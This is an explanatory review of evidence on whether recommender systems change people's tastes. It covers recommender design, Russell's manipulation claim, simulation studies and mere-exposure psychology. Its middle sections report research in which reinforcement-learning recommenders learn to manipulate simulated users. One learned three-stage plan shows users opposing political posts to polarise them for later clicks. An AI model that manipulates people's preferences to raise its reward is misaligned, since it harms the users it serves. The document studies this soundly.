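# Do recommender systems change people's tastes? The evidence and what it implies for AI influence

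## What it means for a recommender to change someone's taste

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what that user will click, watch or rate highly. Recommenders pick the next song on Spotify, the films on a Netflix home page and the posts at the top of an Instagram feed. The first widely known large recommender was Amazon's, in the late 1990s, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies mostly adopted recommenders in the 2010s.

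Critics say that recommender systems not only find things people like but also, over months and years, change what people like. This claim is hard to test, partly because it can mean several things. A preference is a person's disposition to favour one thing over another, given the same options and information, and a preference shift is a change in that disposition. A taste is a preference about what to enjoy, such as a kind of music, food, film or style. Someone who discovers a band and plays nothing else for a month has not necessarily changed her taste, because she may simply have a new option. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) use a broader definition in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, counting as a preference any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking.

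### How a recommender works

Companies keep the details of their recommenders private, but the general design is public knowledge. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced it together from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The system starts with everything it could show. Automated filters remove prohibited items, and a quick, rough model cuts the rest, potentially millions of items, to about 500 plausible candidates. A slower and more accurate model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways, and the system combines those estimates into a score. In its simplest form the score looks like this:

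score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share) + …

Pr(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like the item if it appears. The weights, w, reflect how much the company values each response. Some are negative, such as the weight on a click asking for fewer similar posts. Real formulas also include terms that aren't predictions about the user, such as a penalty for low-quality news. The system sorts the candidates by score, adjusts the order for variety, and shows the top few.

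The responses in the formula are forms of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour that a platform tries to increase, such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Platforms differ in which of these they maximise. YouTube maximised clicks until 2012, when the spread of misleading thumbnails led it to move towards expected watch time, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Platforms predict responses in much the same way, based on how similar users responded to similar items. Newer systems do this with large neural networks; PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported in January 2026 that the social network X ranks posts with a network adapted from the language model Grok-1.

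The platform then records what the user does and uses that record to train its next round of predictions. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their responses to over half a million videos. The question of taste arises because recommendations influence the behaviour that the platform later treats as evidence of what the person wants.

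### Five things a recommendation can change

Suppose a listener plays about two jazz tracks a week. Her streaming service starts recommending jazz, and three months later she plays twenty a week. At least five changes could explain the increase.

The change may be in her consideration set, the items she has in mind when choosing. She has always liked quiet music in the evening and used to pick from the ambient albums she knew. The service introduced her to the pianist Bill Evans, and now she sometimes plays his music instead. She would have enjoyed it as much a year ago if she had known about him.

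Or her beliefs about jazz may have changed. Perhaps she thought it was all long, loud saxophone solos and has learned that a good deal of it is slow piano. She enjoys the same things as before but has a better idea of where to find them. Some of the relevant beliefs are about herself. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, a 2026 paper on preference discovery, models people as learning their own preferences from what they happen to consume. How well they learn depends on how varied that consumption is. If the service only plays her slow jazz late at night, she cannot tell whether she likes jazz or just slow music at bedtime. Her opinion of jazz may change for months while her underlying taste stays fixed, and to an observer this looks like a change in taste.

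A third possibility is that only the rating she reports has changed. Suppose the service displays "95% match" beside an album. She finds the album pleasant enough and, because she saw that number, gives it a thumbs up she would not otherwise have given. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which a number or rating shown beforehand pulls the judgment a person reports toward it. The number doesn't make her enjoy the music more, but the thumbs up goes into her record, the service queues more jazz, she lets the queue run, and her plays go up.

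Her surroundings may have changed instead of her taste. In the first week she followed two jazz artists and saved a playlist, which she now plays every morning while making coffee. Spotify says its recommendations draw on the accounts a person follows, as well as their searches, plays, skips and saves, so following an artist in March can still affect what she hears in June. By then she may be hearing jazz because it comes on, without really choosing it.

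Finally, she may like jazz more than she did. Give her the same two tracks as three months ago, with the same knowledge about both, and she now picks the jazz one where she used to pick the other. This is the only one of the five that is a preference shift, and it is what the critics' claim requires. (Some economists, following Stigler and Becker, in *De Gustibus* (1977), prefer to explain behaviour without ever supposing that underlying tastes change.)

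In all five stories, the service's chart shows the same rise, from two plays a week to twenty. The stories can also occur together. For example, a saved playlist means many more hours of jazz, which might lead the listener to like it. Franklin and colleagues describe preference and behaviour as each causing the other, so showing that the listener's surroundings changed would not show that her taste stayed the same.

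### Why plays alone cannot tell them apart

Platforms mostly infer what people want from what they do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) call the foundational assumption behind this mistaken, and point to the many users who regret the time they spend on platforms that are supposedly giving them what they want. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observing a person's behavior cannot by itself reveal both her preferences and how rationally she pursues them. A listener who plays jazz all day might love it and choose well, or she might be indifferent to it and too busy to change the queue. Inferring her taste from her plays therefore requires an assumption about how she chooses.

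Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes an engineer at the company who listened to sleep music at night and to upbeat electronic music, funk and West African tracks by day. His weekly recommendations filled up with sleepy piano, even though his nighttime plays were a poor guide to the music he wanted recommended. He worked on Spotify's core recommendation systems and still could do little about the problem, so he started building a way for listeners to keep some of their plays out of their taste profiles.

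The causation may also run the other way. Our listener might have been drifting towards jazz anyway, because of a new partner or a film soundtrack. A good recommender would pick up the first signs of this and serve her more jazz, so the recommendations would come before most of the increase without having caused it. To tell whether the system changed her taste, we need a counterfactual baseline, which is what she would have come to prefer without the system or with a neutral one. Economists have worked on a similar problem for decades. People who bought a brand last time are more likely to buy it again, either because the purchase affected them or because they were already inclined to buy that brand. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, traces the difficulty back to work by James Heckman in 1981. Even if the purchase did affect them, it may not have changed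 their tastes. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, tested a change in preferences against other explanations, including the effort of searching for alternatives.

Two kinds of further observation help, and the first is whether the change persists. Researchers can stop the jazz recommendations, wait through a washout period, and see what she plays afterwards. If she is back to two tracks a week within days, the recommendations were probably just putting jazz in front of her. If she stays at twenty, some change has lasted, though it may not be a change in her taste. In a field experiment on a content platform, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found changes that outlasted a temporary campaign and attributed them largely to the recommender, which appeared to have updated based on users' responses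 during the campaign.

This is why choices made away from the platform matter too. At a friend's house, or on a rival service with an empty account, there is no saved playlist, no queue and no model trained on her history. But she still has her memory and beliefs, so she may look up Bill Evans there only because she now knows his name. To measure liking itself, a researcher would have to equalise options and information as well, for example by playing her two unfamiliar tracks without labels and asking which she would like to hear again. The table shows roughly what to expect if only one thing has changed.

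| What changed | Jazz plays after the recommendations stop | Choices on a new service with an empty account | Choice between two unfamiliar, unlabelled tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consideration set | Stay up while she remembers the artists | She looks up the artists she knows | Same as before |
| Beliefs about jazz | Stay up | She seeks out the kind she expects to enjoy | Same as before |
| Reported rating | Fall once the service stops queueing jazz | Little jazz | Same as before |
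| Surroundings | Stay up while the playlist and follows remain | Little jazz | Same as before |
| Liking | Stay up | More jazz | She picks jazz more often |

Each cell also needs a comparison with similar listeners who were randomly assigned to get no jazz recommendations. Without that comparison, the partner or the film soundtrack could still have caused the change.

### Russell's claim and a simpler explanation

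Any changes described so far would be accidental, but the best-known version of the charge is that recommenders change people because doing so gets more clicks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that systems built to maximise clicks don't just show people what they already like to click on. They also "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it is easier to supply a predictable user with things she will click. He wrote that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of such systems.

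The argument doesn't require the system to have malice or understanding. Russell explained in a podcast for the World Economic Forum that the algorithm represents a person only as a history of what it showed her and whether she clicked. From such histories it learns a policy, a rule for what to send next, that maximises the long-term rate of clicking. If some sequence of items changes people so that they click more, training will favour that sequence, whatever else it does to them.

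Asked in the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022) how AI drives polarisation, Russell replied that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies hold the data. He used mathematical models to support the claim that algorithms have learned to manipulate people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-authored, says that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

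Zach Freitas-Groff (2021) asked this question on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but was surprised by the claim that this was already happening. Making people more predictable seemed hard, and he expected any gain from it to be lost in the noise, or to be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they would click on anyway. He also distinguished Russell's claim from a case in which a system introduces someone to a YouTube channel because she will go on to watch the follow-up videos. That gives her information, whereas Russell seemed to be saying that algorithms change what people want with information held constant. A commenter, Ozzie Gooen, thought the line between the two was thin, and asked on which side of it a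 disagreement about abortion would fall. That is a fair point about politics, but the line seems easier to draw for music.

A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation than Russell's. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks feeds it to them. They may well become more extreme as a result and click on more of it. Both explanations allow for people changing, so evidence that a feed made its users more extreme would fit either one. They differ on whether the system serves the content partly because it changes people, as in Russell's explanation, or because it gets clicks now, with the change as a side effect.

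In a case that reallyeli sketched, the two explanations predict different choices. The system chooses between an item with a high chance of a click and an item with a lower chance that polarises those who do click. To take invented numbers, suppose 10 people in 100 click the plain item and are unchanged by it. Only 6 in 100 click the polarising item, but those 6 go on to click 15% of their later recommendations instead of 10%. The polarising item gets 4 fewer clicks at first but leads to 0.3 more in each later round of recommendations, so it comes out ahead after 14 rounds if the change lasts. A system that serves what gets clicks now will choose the plain item. If a system reliably chooses the polarising one, and stops doing so when its training no longer rewards later clicks, that is strong evidence for Russell's mechanism.

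Fourteen rounds is not many on a phone, which weakens the objection that the immediate click must always dominate. The objection about noise is stronger, because the system has to detect that small later difference before it can exploit it, and Narayanan put the share of recommended posts that users engage with at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

Even a system that passed this test might be raising later clicks by introducing people to new channels, so researchers would have to test the people as well. Freitas-Groff proposed exposing one group to a recommender and not another, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first group had become more predictable. He noted that this would still not separate a change in taste from the effect of new information. He also suspected that the experiment would find no effect, and thought a null result would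 be interesting only to someone with access to a real algorithm and the amount of data it normally runs on.

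## Theory and simulation: when a system gains by changing its users

Whether a recommender gains by changing its users depends on how far ahead it counts clicks. A myopic system picks the item most likely to get a click now. A long-horizon system picks items to maximise total clicks over a session, a month or longer. Engineers usually build long-horizon systems with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that lead to more total reward.

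### A ten-round example

Suppose a system makes ten recommendations to one user, one per round. She has a 0.5 probability of clicking an item of the kind she already likes, so showing her only those items would produce an average of 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks.

She clicks another kind of item with probability only 0.3. But suppose two rounds of it change her, so that she clicks with probability 0.7 in each of the remaining eight. The expected total is then

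(2 × 0.3) + (8 × 0.7) = 0.6 + 5.6 = 6.2 clicks.

A long-horizon system will take this detour because 6.2 is more than 5. A short-sighted system compares only 0.3 with 0.5 in each round, so it always shows her the item she likes and never starts the detour.

The change in the user doesn't have to be nearly this large. If p is her click probability in the eight rounds after the detour, the detour breaks even when 0.6 + 8p = 5, which gives p = 4.4 / 8 = 0.55. The two poor rounds lose 0.4 clicks in total, and a longer horizon leaves more rounds to make up that loss. With a hundred rounds instead of ten, the break-even probability falls to about 0.504. However, a system would need a lot of data to detect such a small change.

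A long-horizon system gains in the same way whether the user has acquired a new taste or has only found a channel she would always have enjoyed.

Companies already use objectives of this kind. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system, now running in several parts of Pinterest, whose objective rewards deeper sessions and activity beyond a user's established interests. *RecoMind* (2025) has a shorter horizon, using reinforcement learning to maximise engagement within a single session. That system would get no reward for a change in taste that increased engagement a month later.

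Keeping a system short-sighted can fail as a safeguard. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a simple game in which a program chooses each round to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. A program trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and under ordinary training the programs did.

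The researchers then added a second layer of training. They ran many copies of the program in parallel and periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to score higher, so cooperation often spread, even though each copy was still learning only from its immediate reward. A company that ran several short-sighted recommenders for a month and kept the one with the most clicks would be selecting in a similar way.

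In a toy news recommender, the same selection made click predictions more accurate and made users' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation: interest in a topic rose whenever the system put it at the top. The experiment shows that selection can increase such drift where it exists. They also tried rotating the programs among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This remedy worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

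### How a short-sighted system shifts people by accident

A system can also change people as a side effect, which is a simpler explanation than Russell's. A short-sighted system plays a listener jazz because she has clicked on it before. If hearing jazz makes her like it more, she clicks on it more often, and the system plays more of it.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated this loop for 5,000 rounds, with 100 items and five shown at a time. A click moved the user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and ignoring the item moved it the other way by the same amount. With four of the five recommenders tested, both the items served and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five items. The fifth recommender chose items at random, and the user's interests still drifted, though much more slowly.

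The outcome depends on an assumption about the user. In the simplest version of their model, an item that the system keeps showing follows the rule

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b,

where k and b are fixed numbers. If k is positive, interest feeds on itself and grows without limit, unless it starts exactly at its balance point. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. Take b = 0 and a starting interest of 1. After 50 rounds, interest reaches about 117 when k = 0.1 and falls to about 0.005 when k = −0.1. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the user's own dynamics determine whether interests run away, while the recommender can speed this up or slow it down. Their remedies were to keep adding new items and to keep recommending some at random.

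*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reports a similar result for a bandit, an algorithm that divides its recommendations between items with a good record and items it is still trying out. This simulation also assumed that users' tastes move towards whatever is recommended, while the bandit treated tastes as fixed. The more the bandit relied on items with a good record, the more it could polarise users.

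A feed can also narrow while everyone's tastes stay the same. The toy film recommender in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) learns only from ratings of films it has recommended. It wrongly infers that two users have the same tastes and starts recommending them the same films.

*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) shows that measurement error alone can have this effect. Suppose a tenth of users prefer a niche genre, and the system measures everyone's taste with the same kind of error. When the evidence about a user is weak, the best guess is that she prefers the majority's genre. The niche genre then gets at most a tenth of recommendations, and usually less.

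The opposite can also happen. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* attributes the lasting effect of a temporary campaign to the evidence it supplies about what a user already likes. Before the campaign, the feed showed her too little of it, so she had few chances to reveal her taste.

### Forecasting a shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues proposed a way for a company to forecast how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before deploying it, and to train the recommender to avoid those shifts. They represent each person's tastes and each item as arrows. An item scores 1 if its arrow points the same way as the person's, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

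The first step is to learn how tastes move. A platform's records show what it offered and what each person picked, but not the tastes behind the picks. So a neural network reads a person's history and estimates her current tastes. A formula for how people choose then converts that estimate into a prediction of her next pick:

probability of picking an item ∝ the item's share of the feed × e^(β × score).

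The number β sets how consistently people pick what they like. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded picks, which requires the network to capture how tastes respond to what people see. The choice formula is an assumption, and any inference from behaviour to taste requires an assumption of this kind.

To forecast how a user's tastes would change under a new recommender, the network estimates her tastes, the recommender produces a feed, and the model draws her pick at random from the predicted probabilities. The model adds that pick to her history and repeats the cycle. Averaging over many simulations gives the expected path of her tastes. A variant estimates what she liked when her records began and replays events from there under a different recommender.

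A forecast of a person's tastes needs a baseline for comparison. The ideal baseline would be how her tastes would develop if she could see and take in all the available content herself. Nobody can observe that, so Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that chooses content at random instead, and called the resulting changes in taste "natural preference shifts". They also used a cruder baseline, the person's initial tastes.

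The penalty measures departures from these baselines. Suppose a user picks an item that scores 0.9 by the tastes she developed under the system, but 0.2 by the tastes she would have had under random recommendations. The departure for that round is 0.7. Subtracting such departures from engagement turns the training objective into a weighted sum of three scores for each pick, based on her current, initial and baseline tastes. The experiments weighted the three scores equally, which avoids the ethical question of which tastes a system should serve.

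The table gives the average totals for each system when the researchers trained and scored it using the simulated users' true tastes.

| System | Score by the tastes it produced (engagement) | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
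| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its picks scored below zero when judged by the tastes users would have had under random recommendations. The penalty largely reversed this but cut engagement by about 30%, a loss Carroll and colleagues call slight. That left the penalised long-horizon system with less engagement than the ordinary short-sighted one. They also judged the systems by the sum of the three scores, which the penalised systems had been trained to maximise, so a high sum shows that the training worked but is weaker evidence that users were better off.

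A real company can't see people's true tastes, so it would have to rely on the learned model. The model still ranked the penalised long-horizon system above the unpenalised one, but it underestimated how far the unpenalised system had shifted people's tastes. It estimated that system's score by baseline tastes at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09.

The simulated users followed a rule adapted from Bernheim and colleagues' economic theory of chosen preferences. At each step they tended to adopt more "convenient" tastes, meaning tastes that their expected feed would better satisfy. Carroll and colleagues also made users more consistent in their choices, and so more profitable, in two regions of taste. Under random recommendations most users drifted to the less profitable region, while the long-horizon system drove them to the more profitable one. The researchers say they chose a setting in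 which the system would act on its incentive to manipulate. Their results show that the forecast and the penalty can work in such a setting, but not how common such settings are.

The choice of baseline is also disputable, because random recommendations influence people too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, and accepts that the right baseline depends on the person's culture and stage of development. A teenager's tastes, for example, would probably change a good deal in a year even without a recommender.

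### A system that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied what they call user tampering, in which a system manipulates a person's opinions through its recommendations to get more engagement later. Their test compares the policy the system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system is exploiting user tampering. Researchers can't remove that effect in real people, but they can in a simulation.

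In the simulation, a system recommended 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Whenever a user saw a post from the opposing side, her chance of clicking posts from her own side rose, to a maximum of 0.75.

The system learned a three-stage plan. It showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the sequence, which revealed what kind of users they were. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. It then showed them left-wing posts, which they had become more likely to click. For right-wing users, the plan was reversed. The centrist user, whom the opposing-side rule did not affect, got posts that matched his starting preferences. The system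 also used the plan on simulated users it was not trained on.

This plan is the detour from the ten-round example, and the program found it without being given any information about polarisation. The gain was modest, since a crude policy that recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Yet training produced the polarising plan each time the researchers repeated it, so a system may learn to tamper with its users even when a safer policy would do almost as well.

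The plan works only because seeing opposing posts strengthens the simulated users' existing views. Kasirzadeh and Evans based that rule on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others. If people instead came to like whatever they saw more of, right-wing posts would make a left-wing user warmer to the right. The system would then lose clicks during the second stage without raising her interest in left-wing posts. It would do better to show her left-wing posts from the start.

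### The assumed law decides the result

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) focused on this dependence in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. They ran the same recommenders on simulated users whose preferences changed according to one of three laws, each adapted from a known effect in psychology. One was the mere-exposure effect, in which repeated contact with a thing, without reward or argument, usually makes people like it more. The table shows the results when the system always recommended the item with the highest predicted rating.

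| Law | How taste moves after each item | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | A fixed fraction of the way towards the item | Taste settles on the item that the system keeps repeating |
| Operant conditioning | Towards the item if it beat the user's recent average, away from it if it fell short | Taste swings between strong liking and boredom |
| Hedonic adaptation | A fixed fraction of the way back to a personal baseline | Taste returns to the baseline, whatever the system recommends |

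If each showing under mere exposure moves a person's tastes a tenth of the remaining distance towards an item, ten showings move them about 65% of the way. Under hedonic adaptation, the same ten showings have no effect on someone already at her baseline.

A different assumption about how tastes change can also reverse the result of the ten-round example, which assumed that the user's higher click probability would last. If the extra 0.2 instead halves every round as she returns to her old taste, the last eight rounds yield about 4.4 clicks rather than 5.6. Adding the 0.6 from the first two rounds gives just under 5, slightly less than the system would get without the detour, so a long-horizon system would not try to change her taste.

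Carroll and colleagues' baseline is sensitive in the same way. In Curmei and colleagues' simulations, users who followed the mere-exposure effect and got random recommendations ended up scattered around the centre of the space of tastes, with no strong preferences. If people really work like that, penalising a recommender for departing from the random baseline would partly penalise it for letting users develop strong tastes. Curmei and colleagues also criticised the earlier study for not discussing whether its theory of chosen preferences is relevant to recommenders. Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both papers.

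They also built a recommender that showed only items in the direction a user's tastes were already moving. Under mere exposure, it beat a standard recommender on engagement and variety, two common measures of success, because it moved users through the space of tastes faster. A varied listening history is therefore poor evidence that a system has not changed someone's tastes.

More recent simulations reach different results because they make different assumptions about users. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) lets users consume less when their opinions drift. Under one such rule, a user's opinion can move but ends each period within a set distance of where it began. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, likewise model users who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their original preferences,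 and note that the platform does better when users are passive. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) sets its simulated users' openness to new things in advance, with a written prompt instructing some to broaden their horizons and others to rely heavily on the system.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. At each step, a simulated shopper either takes a recommendation or chooses from a set of popular, familiar and unknown items. The researchers periodically retrain the recommender on the resulting purchases. Individual shoppers came to buy a wider range of things, while demand across all shoppers concentrated on fewer items. When these shoppers choose for themselves, the value they place on an item depends mainly on its popularity, plus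 random noise. The model gives them no lasting personal taste for particular items that a recommendation could change, so its results are about purchases rather than tastes.

Even a simulator built from real behaviour has this limitation. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains one on users' histories and compares recommenders by the total engagement each produces over ten turns. To check that the simulator responds to history, the researchers changed some of a user's past five-star ratings to one star. Its predictions for the same new item changed, as they should. This shows that the predictions depend on the user's recorded tastes, but not how those tastes would have developed under a different feed.

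Researchers in the field acknowledge much of this. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that studies differ so much in approach, and report so little about their methods, that their results are hard to interpret, generalise or replicate. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) warns that the choice of behavioural model strongly affects a simulation's results.

Simulation can show that if people change in a certain way, a certain kind of training will produce a system that exploits it, as Kasirzadeh and Evans did for one case. It cannot show that people do change in that way, or by how much, or that any deployed system has exploited it. Fitting a model to real data doesn't fully solve the problem, because different tastes can lead to the same choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it caused no trouble in their experiments, but their users were simulated, so they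 could check their estimates against the users' true tastes.

Curmei and colleagues point out that the laws predict different patterns in a user's ratings. Under mere exposure, ratings should stay fairly steady while the recommended content changes, whereas under operant conditioning they should rise and fall in cycles. A platform could look for these patterns in its own data. Curmei and colleagues did not look for them, and they knew of no evidence in psychology for the cycles their model produced.

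## Laboratory experiments on mere exposure

Many experiments support the mere-exposure effect, the rise in liking with repetition that Curmei and colleagues built into one of their simulations. The laboratory suits the question of taste because researchers can decide at random which items each person sees most often, so a new partner or a film soundtrack can't explain the result. They often choose items so meaningless that people can learn almost nothing about them. If ratings still rise, either people like the items more or they have only changed the ratings they report, and the experiments are less good at separating those two explanations.

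### Zajonc's experiments

The modern research began with Robert Zajonc, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, who proposed in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968) that perceiving a thing repeatedly is enough to improve a person's attitude towards it.

In his first experiment, 72 people took part in what they believed was a study of pronouncing foreign words. The experimenter showed a card for about two seconds, read out the "Turkish" word on it and had the participant repeat it. Of the 12 words, each participant saw two once, two twice, two 5 times, two 10 times and two 25 times, and never saw the other two. The experimenter then explained that the words were adjectives and asked the participant to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, how good or bad each word's meaning was.

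Zajonc rotated the words, so that one person might see a word 25 times and another might see it once or not at all. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less. If repetition made no difference, the chance of all 12 going that way would be about 1 in 4,000.

Saying a word gets easier with practice, which might have explained the result, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at. People guessed more favorable meanings for 11 of the 12 characters when they had seen them more often. Both experiments asked what people thought a word or character meant, not whether they liked it. A third experiment showed participants yearbook photographs of men and asked how much they might like each one. Nine of the 12 men got higher ratings when people had seen their photographs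 more often.

Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 1 exposure to 2, for example, would raise ratings about as much as going from 10 to 20. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words. Ten more exposures would barely change someone's rating of a word they had already seen a thousand times.

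All of these were ratings, but Zajonc also described an earlier experiment by Becknell, Wilson and Baird in which people chose between products. Women watched slides of nonsense syllables and then chose between boxes of nylon stockings branded with those syllables. They tended to prefer the box with the syllable they had seen more often.

### How large the effect is, and when it reverses

In 1989 the psychologist Robert Bornstein combined the results of 208 experiments in a meta-analysis. The correlation (r) between exposure and liking was about 0.26, where 0 would mean that liking had no consistent tendency to rise or fall with repetition and 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly. Exposure therefore accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in ratings (0.26 squared).

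It may be easier to picture an experiment in which half the items are repeated and half are new. The usual conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.52 / 0.966 ≈ 0.54,

where d is the gap between the two average ratings, measured in standard deviations. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, repeated items score about 0.8 points higher. Pick one rating of a repeated item and one of a new item at random, and the repeated item will have the higher rating about 65% of the time, assuming ratings follow a bell curve. That is a respectable effect for psychology, but a person's other reasons for liking or disliking something could easily outweigh it.

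Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner report in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* that Bornstein found the effect to be stronger under conditions including complex items, brief showings, relatively few repetitions and a delay before the rating. The delay matters for whether exposure causes lasting change, because a temporary increase in liking would fade before the rating.

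More repetition does not always mean more liking. In 2017 Matthew Montoya and colleagues analysed 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking generally rose with exposure and then fell. A simple formula with this shape is

liking = a + b × n − c × n²,

where n is the number of exposures. With invented values of b = 0.1 and c = 0.005, liking peaks at 10 exposures, half a point above where it started, and is back at its starting level after 20. The rise and fall appeared for visual items of all kinds but not for sounds.

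A formula like this can also fit a rise that levels off, so the fitted curve does not prove that people came to like things less. Some experiments do show a real decline, though it is hard to predict. Szpunar and colleagues describe a 1972 experiment in which Zajonc and others showed people reproductions of artworks. Liking rose up to five exposures and then fell steadily. When the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of men and nonsense syllables, liking rose and did not fall.

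### Why repetition might raise liking

Zajonc's explanation was that people are wary of anything new because it might be dangerous, and that they come to like it more as harmless encounters reduce their wariness. He tested this by measuring skin conductance, a sign of arousal, while people looked at nonsense words. The response to a word shrank each time it reappeared and levelled off after seven or eight showings. A word that first appeared late in the session still produced a strong response, so people had not simply got used to the experiment.

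Other psychologists later added boredom to the explanation. Boredom grows with repetition and eventually outweighs the benefit of feeling safe, which can explain why liking rises and then falls. But this version gives no obvious reason why sounds should be an exception. It also suggests that repetition should make people like a disliked but harmless thing a good deal more, when it often increases their liking only a little or not at all.

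Other explanations start from fluency, the ease with which people process something they have encountered before. In one version, people enjoy that ease. In another, they notice it, don't know where it came from and take it as a sign that they like the thing. The best-known evidence for the second version is a 1980 experiment in which Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc showed people polygons five times each, for a thousandth of a second at a time. When people then saw an old polygon beside a new one, they preferred the old one 60% of the time but identified it as the familiar one only 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

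If that version of the fluency account is right, the effect should weaken once people realise they have seen something before. The evidence is mixed. According to Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, newer studies have found that the effect may be smaller or absent when people are unaware of the exposure. People also sometimes enjoy difficult art because it is hard to take in, which fluency does not easily explain.

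Mrkva and Van Boven think that how much people like a thing depends on how often it appears relative to the things around it, because frequent items stand out and people like what stands out. They compared earlier experiments in which people saw Chinese characters nine times each and rated them from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.77 when other characters in the slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. These figures come from different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain them. Mrkva and Van Boven therefore ran an experiment that varied relative and absolute frequency separately. Higher relative frequency increased liking, but absolute frequency had no significant effect.

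Mrkva and Van Boven also argue that standing out makes people's judgments more extreme. For something unpleasant, a more extreme judgment means more dislike, which would offset some of the extra liking and explain why unpleasant things gain less. Another part of their case is weaker. Bornstein found an effect when people saw a mixture of items but no significant one when they saw a single item repeatedly, as one would expect if items compete to stand out. The 2017 meta-analysis, however, found the rise and fall under both arrangements. Mrkva and Van Boven say only that standing out partially explains the effect, and the experiments on music suggest they are right to be cautious.

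### Two music experiments with different results

Szpunar and colleagues played 40 students 15-second excerpts of orchestral music. In one session, each student heard two excerpts twice, two 8 times and two 32 times. Half of the students had to name the lead instrument each time, which made them listen closely. The other half heard the music quietly in the left ear while a Stephen King story played in the right, and had to press buttons whenever the narrator said "the" or "and".

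The students who listened closely liked the excerpts more up to 8 hearings, but after 32 their ratings were back to the level of music they had never heard. Their average ratings ranged from 3.50 to 4.65 on the seven-point scale. The students who were following the story liked the music more with each increase in hearings, up to 32. They also remembered it slightly better the more they heard it, which counts against the idea that recognising something cancels the effect.

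Another of their experiments used short sequences of plain piano notes. This time, close listening made no difference to how much people liked the music, while background listening raised liking a little, even after 64 repetitions.

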